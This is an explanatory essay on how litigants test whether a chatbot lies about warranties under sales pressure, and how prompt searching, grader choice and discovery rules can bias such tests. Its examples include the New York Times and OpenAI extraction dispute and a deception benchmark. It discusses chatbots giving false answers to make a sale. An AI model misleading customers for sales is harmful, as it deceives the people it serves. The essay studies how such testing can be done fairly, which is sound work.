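Either side can also search for a favourable result by changing the grader. Researchers now often use language models to label text, for example to mark which political speeches mention the economy, and then run statistics on the labels. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warn that anyone doing this can keep rewording the instructions until the labels support the desired conclusion. They call this "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) and want researchers to document the whole process that led to the final prompt. The paper is an opinion piece with no experiment, and it mostly advises against using language models for data analysis.

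Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models and several wordings of the instructions, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 plausible hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from reference labels.

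| What a searcher could do with the models and prompts tested | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Make a non-existent effect look significant | 94.4% |
| Hide a real effect | 98.1% |
| Make a real effect look significant in the wrong direction | 68.3% |

These figures count a hypothesis if at least one combination of model and prompt gave the wrong answer, so they show how often someone searching for a wrong answer could find one. Baumann and colleagues also measured how often people would reach a wrong conclusion if they picked one reasonable combination without trying to cheat. This happened about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with the smallest. Among hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. The errors more often missed real effects than found false ones, so a careless choice of grader would tend to help the company.

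The analysis treats a hypothesis as having no effect when the reference labels gave a p-value above 0.05, so some of the "non-existent" effects may be real. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, which means that no style of wording is reliably worse than another across thousands of hypotheses. This is compatible with the claim that a few rewordings can prove almost anything, because for any one hypothesis, a searcher with 18 models and a handful of wordings will usually find a combination that gives the wrong answer.

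The grader in a pressure test usually has a simpler task than in these studies, which is to decide whether an answer contradicts a known fact. The risk still applies, because a grader that misjudges certain answers will misjudge them again on a rerun. Repeating the test would confirm the wrong result, and only human labels would expose it. In the labelling study, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. But even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, presumably because small samples miss real effects.

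### How automation makes searching cheap

A person might write 20 framings in an afternoon, while a language model can write thousands. A short program can then send each one to the chatbot, pass the answers to a grader and rank the framings by the rise in falsehoods. Testing 10,000 framings on 200 scenarios each takes 2 million answers. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports news publishers' calculation that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. At that rate, 2 million answers that long would cost about $14,000. Grading and long instructions would add to the bill, but many litigants could afford it.

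The program can also build on its results by keeping the best framings from one round, asking the language model for variations on them, and testing those in the next. Suppose the first round tries 100 framings and finds one with a 25-point rise. The second tries 100 rewordings of that framing, whose effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. That is half the spread between framings, roughly the proportion that Islam and colleagues found. The best rewording brings the rise to about 38 points. Two rounds of 100 therefore find about as large a rise as one blind search through 10,000 framings.

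Such a search also tends to drift towards strange wording. The procedure does not favour framings that resemble what a shop would write, so after many rounds it may select a paragraph that no retailer has ever used. The expert can add a filter for realism, but the other side can question that choice too.

### How hard did The New York Times have to try?

The best-documented dispute over how hard a party searched for a favourable result concerns copying rather than lying. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train language models. Exhibit J of its complaint gave 100 examples of GPT-4 producing passages from Times articles.

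In its motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) told the court that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts". It complained that the prompts contained portions of the articles the Times wanted the model to reproduce. The Times had not revealed its settings, or whether it had used a system prompt (background instructions that tell a model how to behave). OpenAI also objected that the articles in the exhibit were between two and a half and twelve years old, although subscribers mostly read recent news. In effect, it was accusing the Times of searching over prompts, settings and scenarios.

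The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) called the hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, as the exhibit showed. It said it had to do this because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trains its models on. In the paragraph answering the charge, the newspaper doesn't say how many attempts it made.

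The Times has the better argument on whether the model had stored the articles. The number of attempts hardly matters there, because a model doesn't reproduce several paragraphs of a particular article by luck. But OpenAI has the better argument on how often ChatGPT's users receive such passages, since 100 successes in tens of thousands of deliberate attempts provide no information about ordinary use. A plaintiff in the warranty case can't simply reuse the Times's argument about storage, because a chatbot that errs 8% of the time will, on average, produce a false warranty answer after a dozen or so attempts even with no incentive.

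The searches have since become much larger. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the tests that each side's experts ran in the combined case, which now includes several other news publishers.

| Test, as OpenAI describes it | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI's expert) | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
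| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles (OpenAI's expert) | Over 68,000 answers | No verbatim passages |
| Prompts designed to extract 19 articles (OpenAI's expert) | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Prompts designed to force copying (publishers' experts) | Over 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the works |

These descriptions of both parties' work come from one party, but they show how the result depends on the question being tested. The search of real conversations estimates frequency, and the two sides got similar rates. The expert for the Times and the Daily News publishers found 0.00011%, and OpenAI's expert found 0.00012%. The prompts designed to extract text measure what the model can be made to produce, so their results depend on how hard someone tries.

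OpenAI's zero in 68,000 is also less precise than it looks. If all the answers were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one in 23,000. If answers about the same article tend to be alike, the evidence is closer to 710 independent observations, and the limit is about 0.4% of articles.

OpenAI's strongest point is that 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special configurations, extracted so little. When a search is that large, a small result is good evidence for the defendant and a large result is weak evidence for the plaintiff. But a small percentage can still be many works. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to PPC Land, so 1% would be 60,000.

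The publishers reply that OpenAI controlled what anyone could find. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of the records they had requested, skewing the sample of 20 million conversations. They also alleged that OpenAI had privately searched its own data while telling the court it couldn't do so efficiently. The motion was still pending when both sides asked for summary judgment in September.

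MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* reports a further complaint that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by adding filters that made it harder to draw out the publishers' own material. A company may have good reasons to fix a fault raised in a lawsuit, but an expert can't show what the old system did by testing the repaired one. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of outputs from before it introduced a filter against such copying. A retailer that rewrites its chatbot's instructions after a complaint would create the same problem for the customer's expert.

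OpenAI was still trying to find out how the newspaper had obtained its examples. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March, more than two years after the complaint, the company asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it.

Parties can also select research before it reaches an expert's report. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, lawyers for plaintiffs suing the company failed to disclose that they had funded a key study they cited. The plaintiffs withdrew the study in October 2026 after the court granted OpenAI's motion.

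### When searching is legitimate investigation

Trying many prompts is often the only way to discover how a system fails. A customer's lawyer who suspects that a chatbot misleads people about warranties can't read its instructions before the lawsuit begins, so has to experiment. The retailer's engineers should do the same before launch. The Times defended its probing of OpenAI's model on this ground, arguing that the company's secrecy made it necessary.

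Bavli accepts that exploration is valuable and proposes using some of the data to develop a method and the rest to test it. This is easier with a chatbot than with hiring records, because an expert can always collect new answers from a chatbot. An expert can search through 1,000 framings, pick one, and then test it on new scenarios. The second test gives a valid p-value and an unexaggerated effect size, however long the search was. It filters out framings that did well only by chance, but its result applies to the chosen framing and not to pressure in general.

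Sometimes a result about one framing is enough. Suppose an expert finds a question about water damage that the chatbot answers falsely in 48 of 50 runs with the sales target and in 1 of 50 without it. If the sales target is the retailer's own, the expert varied only the customer's words, and any customer who asks the same question will probably get the same false answer. The parties can then dispute only how many customers ask it. If the chatbot handles 100,000 warranty questions a year and one in 1,000 is this question, about 100 customers ask it each year. If the question is 300 words of strange text that no customer would type, the number may be zero.

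A single reliable falsehood can also disprove a company's advertising claim that its assistant "never misleads you to make a sale." That claim covers every framing, so it doesn't matter whether the expert found the falsehood on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. The number of attempts does matter if the company claimed only that its assistant rarely misleads.

If the company's own engineers found the water-damage question before launch and left the instructions unchanged, their record would help to show that the company knew about the problem or was reckless. Courts should be careful with this inference, because a developer that runs millions of tests will find some falsehoods in any current model, and treating each one as proof of bad faith would give companies a reason to stop looking. Courts can learn more from what the engineers did next and from whether the framing that failed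 resembled the one that customers encountered.

A wide search that finds nothing deserves credit on the same terms. Suppose a retailer's expert tries 10,000 varied, realistic framings on a chatbot whose average response to pressure is zero, and the largest true rise is 3 points. The largest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so the standard deviation across framings would be less than one point. That is much stronger evidence than a single test in which the chatbot behaved well, as long as the expert reports all 10,000 results and the grader could have recognised a falsehood in any of them.

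## Disclosure, advance planning and neutral testing

Holm's method and other corrections require knowing how many framings a party tried, and usually only that party knows. The opponent has to find out through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side hands over relevant evidence. In the few federal cases on this question, lawyers have mostly kept their failed prompts private, while an expert witness had to disclose hers. A party can therefore try to hide how many framings it tested by having its lawyers do the testing.

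### Who has to show failed prompts

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. Their complaint included prompts that had led ChatGPT to summarize the books accurately. OpenAI asked for the prompts that had failed to produce such summaries, and for the account settings used with all the prompts. The authors refused, citing the work-product doctrine, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

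*California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking*, by Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, describes the first ruling. In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the plaintiffs to produce everything from their testing. He considered the test results "more in the nature of bare facts" than work product, and held that the plaintiffs had in any case waived protection by putting a large subset of them in the complaint. The failed tests were also relevant to OpenAI's defence. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI could simply question its own chatbot, but Illman replied that it could not replicate their results without the exact prompts and settings.

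In August 2024, the district judge in *Tremblay* overturned the magistrate judge's discovery ruling. The plaintiffs' lawyers had written the prompts, so the prompts contained their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT" and were opinion work product, which courts almost never order a party to disclose. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the plaintiffs still had to disclose all the prompts and outputs behind the successful tests in their complaint, but they could withhold those from failed tests.

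In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed *Tremblay* in the May 2025 order that also set the sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs. The music publishers had questioned Claude before suing, and had produced about 4,659 records, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. Anthropic wanted the remaining records. The publishers alleged that Claude gave users lyrics easily, and Anthropic replied that this argument fails "if those successes required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". A retailer could make the same reply to a customer who claims its chatbot readily misstates the warranty.

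Magistrate Judge van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that failed prompts are work product. The publishers had waived some protection by relying on part of their investigation, but a waiver extends only as far as fairness to the opponent requires, and Anthropic had asked for every prompt the publishers had entered. She denied the request without prejudice, so Anthropic could make narrower requests for the facts behind particular contentions. Nobody yet knew what evidence the publishers would use to show that Claude gave out lyrics easily. A retailer would probably do better to wait until the customer's expert has given an opinion on how readily the chatbot misleads people, and then ask how many attempts the testing involved.

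Expert witnesses get less protection. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and other companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, worked with a research assistant who used GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from those the defendants had produced. Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose them.

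Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) sets out the three arguments that Farrish rejected:

- CLF argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery, but Farrish held that an expert's method is open to discovery and that filtering the documents was part of the method.
- The parties had agreed not to seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications", but he found that wording too unclear to cover AI prompts.
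- CLF said that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts, but her own assistant had written of "prompt[s]" in a declaration.

The law firm Dechert adds that CLF could instead state under oath that no such prompts existed, at the risk of sanctions if that proved untrue.

CLF objected, and in June District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he considered the objection. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) called the precedent behind the order "thin" and warned that it might lead to demands for entire chat histories. Shell's brief, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026), argued that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules."

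According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), Oliver ruled for Shell in November 2026, rejecting every objection and adding a second ground for the order. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 requires an expert's report to include the basis for each opinion, and he held that prompts that determine what an expert reads are part of that basis. On this view, an expert must disclose those prompts with the report even if nobody asks for them. CLF has until December 18, 2026 to comply but may have little to produce, since it told Shell in 2025 that it had stored no experimental prompts.

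Oliver's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to a pressure test, where the prompts are the experiment itself. Oreskes used hers to find documents, which she then had to read and interpret.

People other than lawyers and expert witnesses also run tests. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) contrasts two February 2026 rulings on prompts that the parties wrote themselves. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had consulted a public AI service on his own initiative, and the judge gave the resulting documents no protection. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment case kept her prompts private because she had prepared them for the lawsuit. The table shows where each kind of tester in the warranty case would probably stand.

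| Who ran the tests | What the opponent will probably see |
|---|---|
| **The customer, before hiring a lawyer** | Possibly everything |
| **The customer's or the retailer's lawyers** | The prompts and answers that their side relies on |
| **A consultant who won't testify** | Nothing, except in exceptional circumstances |
| **An expert who testifies** | All the prompts behind the opinion, if the court follows *Conservation Law Foundation* |
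| **The retailer's engineers, in ordinary work before any dispute** | Most of it, as ordinary business records |

### How a party can use the gap

The third row comes from Rule 26(b)(4)(D), which generally bars discovery of what a consultant knows unless the consultant is going to testify. Suppose the customer's lawyers hire a consultant who won't testify, and the consultant tries 10,000 framings and finds one that raises the chatbot's falsehood rate by 39 points. The lawyers then ask a second expert to test that framing carefully on 200 new scenarios. The second expert preserves and discloses every prompt, reports a correct p-value, and can honestly testify to having tried only one framing.

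The retailer can do the same in the other direction, and more cheaply if it or its supplier runs the model. Its lawyers can also order the tests after a complaint arrives, which moves the results from the last row of the table to the second.

The new test screens out a framing whose earlier result was due to chance, but not one whose effect really is unusual, so the jury may mistake this framing's effect for the chatbot's general response to pressure. The opponent can best address this through cross-examination, because an expert who doesn't know who chose the framing, or from how many, has no basis for calling it typical.

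Kaye and Stern cite a 1989 National Research Council panel that considered it improper for a lawyer to consult a series of experts without telling the one who finally testifies about the earlier consultations. The panel based this view on lawyers' duty not to mislead the court. But this was a recommendation, and Rule 26 does not require lawyers to tell the testifying expert.

### Should lawyers have to disclose their searches?

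The main argument for protecting a lawyer's failed prompts from disclosure is that they reveal the case the lawyer is trying to build. A retailer that saw fifty failed questions about refurbished phones would learn what the customer's lawyers suspect and that they have not yet proved it. Lawyers who had to hand over every failure might also test less or avoid keeping records. Customers would then lose one of the few ways to discover how a secretive company's chatbot behaves.

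Defenders of the protection can also argue that the opponent doesn't need the failures, because it can run its own tests. That is mostly true when the opponent is a retailer, but much less so when it is the customer, who lacks the company's access to the model and its records. So a rule that treats both sides alike protects the company's search better than the customer's.

The argument for disclosure is that a selected result can't be interpreted without knowing how it was selected. Prompts can also reveal what an expert was asked to find. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert witness who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The words in the headline come from the expert's prompts, which a jury would not have seen if it had been given only the finished report.

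A judge could order the lawyers to disclose how many attempts they made without disclosing the content. If they said "We tried 1,000 framings at the chatbot's normal temperature", the retailer would learn almost nothing about their theories, but a statistician could judge how much weight the best result deserves. Neither *Tremblay* nor *Concord* ruled separately on a request for the number alone. Lawyers might argue over whether a reworded prompt counts as a new framing, so the judge could ask instead for the number of answers generated, which appears on the AI company's bill.

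A party could also keep its search secret by limiting its claim to how the chatbot behaves under the retailer's own instructions. If the customer's lawyers want to argue that the chatbot misleads customers whenever a sale is at stake, they should have to reveal how many tests they ran.

### Rule 702 and the proposed Rule 707

Discovery gives the opposing party access to evidence, but expert testimony must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702 to reach the jury. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) gives the abstract of an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that these requirements already oblige testifying experts to show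 that the AI tools they rely on are reliable. If he is right, an expert who relies on a pressure test must show that its AI grader is reliable.

Rule 702 doesn't mention selective testing, but a judge can still use the rule to limit testimony based on it. An expert who tested one framing supplied by a lawyer has sufficient data for an opinion about that framing, but not for one about how the chatbot responds to sales targets in general. The judge could admit the first opinion and exclude the second. Missing records of how the framing was chosen should count against the party offering the expert, because that party must show that the testimony is admissible and experts would otherwise benefit from keeping no records.

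The federal judiciary has also considered a new rule for AI evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 may not apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who merely pressed the button. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to Rule 702's standards. The public comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It redrafted the text so that a party would ordinarily need an expert and would have to notify the other side, and it planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting.

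The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee's parent body also took no action in June. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem, and the American Association for Justice feared that the original text would apply to routine evidence such as surveillance footage. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

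Rule 707 would rarely affect a pressure test, even if the judiciary adopted it. An expert normally presents the test, so Rule 702 already applies. The chatbot's false answers fall outside both rules when a party offers them only to show what the chatbot told people, because nobody is relying on the chatbot's opinion about warranties. Rule 707 could matter if a retailer offered a software-generated honesty score through an employee who knew nothing about how the software graded the answers. The draft committee note would then point the judge towards useful questions, such as which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether others can reproduce the output.

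### Preregistration

Psychologists faced a similar problem with selective reporting in the 2010s, when large projects repeated published studies and only about half gave the same result. Beerdsen (2025), in *Unsticking Litigation Science*, mainly blames "Analytical Flexibility", the freedom to change data collection or analysis along the way. It can mislead even honest researchers, and readers usually can't detect it from the finished paper. Researchers in psychology and related fields now routinely preregister their studies, recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data. Beerdsen finds that courts have absorbed almost nothing from this change and that expert witnesses "essentially proceed as they always have".

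In an earlier article, *Litigation Science After the Knowledge Crisis* (2021), Beerdsen argued that current procedure can't give judges the information they need to assess how reliable such evidence is. Kaye and Stern cite that article and suggest that pretrial procedures could, in some cases, require experts to specify their study design and analysis in detail before collecting data.

In the warranty case, the expert would file a dated plan with the court or exchange it with the other side. The plan would fix the model version, the temperature, both sets of instructions, the scenarios, the number of runs, the grader and its scoring rule. It would also name the primary comparison, the smallest effect of interest and when testing stops. After that, the expert can't switch to a more favorable scoring rule or keep adding scenarios until the p-value falls below 0.05. Writing the plan takes perhaps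 a few days. The bigger problem is that something will go wrong, such as a grader marking "You're all set" as a false promise, so the plan should allow dated amendments, preferably made before anyone has compared the two conditions.

Preregistration works less well for studies of chatbots than for studies of people, because trial runs on a chatbot are quick and inexpensive. An expert can run a full pressure test in about an hour and then register the version that succeeded, whereas a psychologist can seldom afford to run a 400-person study in secret before registering it. Requiring a sworn statement of all earlier tests would help, but it conflicts with *Tremblay* if the lawyers ran those tests.

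The plan is therefore most valuable when neither side has much to choose. If the primary comparison is the retailer's real instructions with and without the sales target, neither side can use private test runs to find more dramatic wording, because the retailer has already written the instructions. Either side could still use private runs to pick a favorable neutral condition, set of scenarios or grader, so the parties should agree on those.

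### A complete log

A full log records every prompt, answer, score, model version, setting and time, including those from failed runs. The opponent can use it to count the framings, rerun any of them and check whether the expert dropped a scoring rule after disappointing results. Storage costs almost nothing, since 2 million answers of 500 words each come to roughly 6 gigabytes of text. The main drawbacks are the loss of privacy and the demand on the opponent's time, because a log that size is useless to a party that can't afford to analyse it.

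The expert could edit the log before handing it over. One safeguard is to send the opponent a digital fingerprint of the log every evening, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. If anyone later deletes a line, the code no longer matches. The opponent learns nothing about the prompts from the fingerprint.

An order for logs won't reveal runs that nobody logged, for example on a consultant's account. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's own records may show some of those runs. But when a customer sues the developer, those records are held by a party to the case, and nobody outside the company can check its internal tests in the same way. The order should therefore also require a sworn list of everyone who tested the model for the side producing the logs.

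Even with an accurate log, Holm's method can't always be applied, because it requires the number of tests, and a search in which each framing was developed from the previous one has no definite number. The opponent then has to treat the whole search as exploratory and ask for a new test.

### A pool of framings drawn at random

The parties can agree on a list of framings and test a random sample, so that neither has to police the other's searches. Each side might nominate 50 framings. The court's clerk would then draw 25 at random from the combined list, and a program would run each of those once. This prevents either side from reporting only the framings it likes. Because the draw is random, the results can also be used to estimate the result for the whole list, with a confidence interval that allows for differences between framings.

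The parties will then fight over what goes into the pool. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose average response to pressure is zero, the 50 framings most favorable to the company, out of 10,000, would lower the falsehood rate by about 29 points on average. If the company nominated those 50 and the customer's lawyers wrote their 50 without testing, the pool would show an average fall of more than 14 points, and the random draw would carry over the bias from the company's search.

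A partial remedy is to let each side strike nominated instructions that no real shop would use, much as lawyers strike potential jurors. Better still, the pool could come from material that nobody wrote for the lawsuit, such as the retailer's earlier drafts and instructions from its other branches or similar shops, though collecting it takes longer and may require subpoenas. Each party should also state whether it has already tried its nominations on the model, though it could evade this requirement by having a consultant test them.

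### A confirming test on held-out framings

The claim that a chatbot misleads people whenever a sale is at stake implies that it will do so under sales framings nobody has tried. To test this, a party can have somebody independent write, say, 20 new sales framings and keep them sealed until the expert has filed the prediction and the analysis plan. The size of the expert's earlier search then no longer matters, so the lawyers can keep their failed prompts private.

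Suppose the expert's favourite framing raises a chatbot's falsehood rate by 25 points, but pressure doesn't change the rate on average across framings. In a test of 20 held-out framings with 200 scenarios each, the average change would usually fall within about 5 points of zero, and the claim that pressure generally raises the rate would fail. If pressure raised the rate by 9 points on average, the same test would usually detect it.

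This remedy fits the work-product cases best because it protects the opponent against a hidden search without exposing the lawyers' prompts. It requires paying an independent writer and generating 8,000 answers for one run in each condition. It can also be unfair to a plaintiff with a narrower claim, because a chatbot that responds only to the retailer's real instructions may not respond to 20 invented ones. A plaintiff who sues over those instructions should keep them fixed and hold out new customer questions.

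Held-out framings work only once. A developer whose servers run the test can see the prompts as they arrive and could adjust the model or its filters before the next round. A party could also test fresh sets privately and report only the set that worked. If a chatbot had no average response to pressure, a party that tried 20 sets would still get at least one statistically significant rise in falsehoods about 40% of the time. The court should therefore allow one registered confirming test, with the model version frozen and the framings released to both sides at the same moment.

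### A court-appointed tester

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint an expert whom neither party chose. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side can cross-examine the expert. In a civil case, the parties normally share the fee as the judge directs. A neutral tester has no client who benefits from a search for favorable results. The court could also require the retailer to give the tester access to the exact model and instructions under a confidentiality order. The customer's own expert might struggle to get that access.

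A neutral tester still has to choose a neutral prompt, a grader and a set of scenarios, and can make a bad choice in good faith. Baumann and colleagues' labelling study showed how often one reasonable choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. A jury may trust the court's expert so much that nobody notices the error. The tester should therefore report results from several specifications, and the parties should remain free to call their own experts, as Rule 706 allows.

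The parties can also try to influence the tester. A developer that has privately run millions of prompts knows which reasonable-sounding settings make its model look honest, and can recommend them. The customer's lawyers can suggest topics on which they have already seen the chatbot fail. The judge can reduce this influence by requiring each side to disclose any earlier results for whatever it proposes. A party that doesn't want to disclose them can leave the choice to the tester.

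In a dispute over one phone, all of this would cost far more than the phone. A court-appointed tester makes sense in a class action, a regulator's case or a suit against a developer. In a small claim, the parties can probably justify no more than a test of the retailer's real instructions, with a grader both sides accept.

### Preregistering for the next model

A June 2026 proposal takes a different approach to the rehearsal problem in research that uses language models to label or generate data. Researchers would finalise the procedure on existing models, register the analysis and a list of eligible future models, and then run the confirming analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist when they finalise the procedure, they can't tune their prompts to it.

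A test of the proposal used two tasks with known answers, 20 models from four providers and 11 combinations of model settings and analysis. The protocol would have stopped a manipulated result from carrying over to the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. The experiment was registered in advance, as the proposal itself requires. Seven combinations had produced a manipulated result on the existing model, and six of them failed to do so on the next one.

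That success depends on using the model as a measuring instrument. In the research the protocol addresses, the facts being measured stay the same when the model changes, so if a finding about political speeches disappears with a new model, the old model was probably at fault. In a lawsuit over a chatbot, the model itself is being measured. The next version may lie less because its developer fixed the problem, or more because its training changed, and neither result shows how the version that misinformed the customer behaved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 moved in opposite directions under pressure in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, so a result's failure to carry over to another model is weak evidence that it was false. A retailer could use the protocol unfairly by insisting on a newer, better model and then presenting that model's honesty as a refutation.

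The protocol does suit the grader, which is a measuring instrument. The parties could agree to grade the answers with the first eligible model released after they file their plans, so that neither expert can try it out beforehand. They would still need human labels to measure its error rates. The protocol could also help if the customer asks for an order covering the company's future chatbots, or claims that the developer's training methods produce models that mislead people for money, because both the order and the claim would concern more than one version.

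Testing a claim about a past conversation requires the model version used in it, and developers regularly retire old versions. Parties must preserve relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but the retailer may only rent the model from a developer that isn't a party. The customer's lawyers should therefore write early to ask the developer to keep a working copy of that version, and the retailer to keep its instructions, settings and filters as they were on the day of the conversation.
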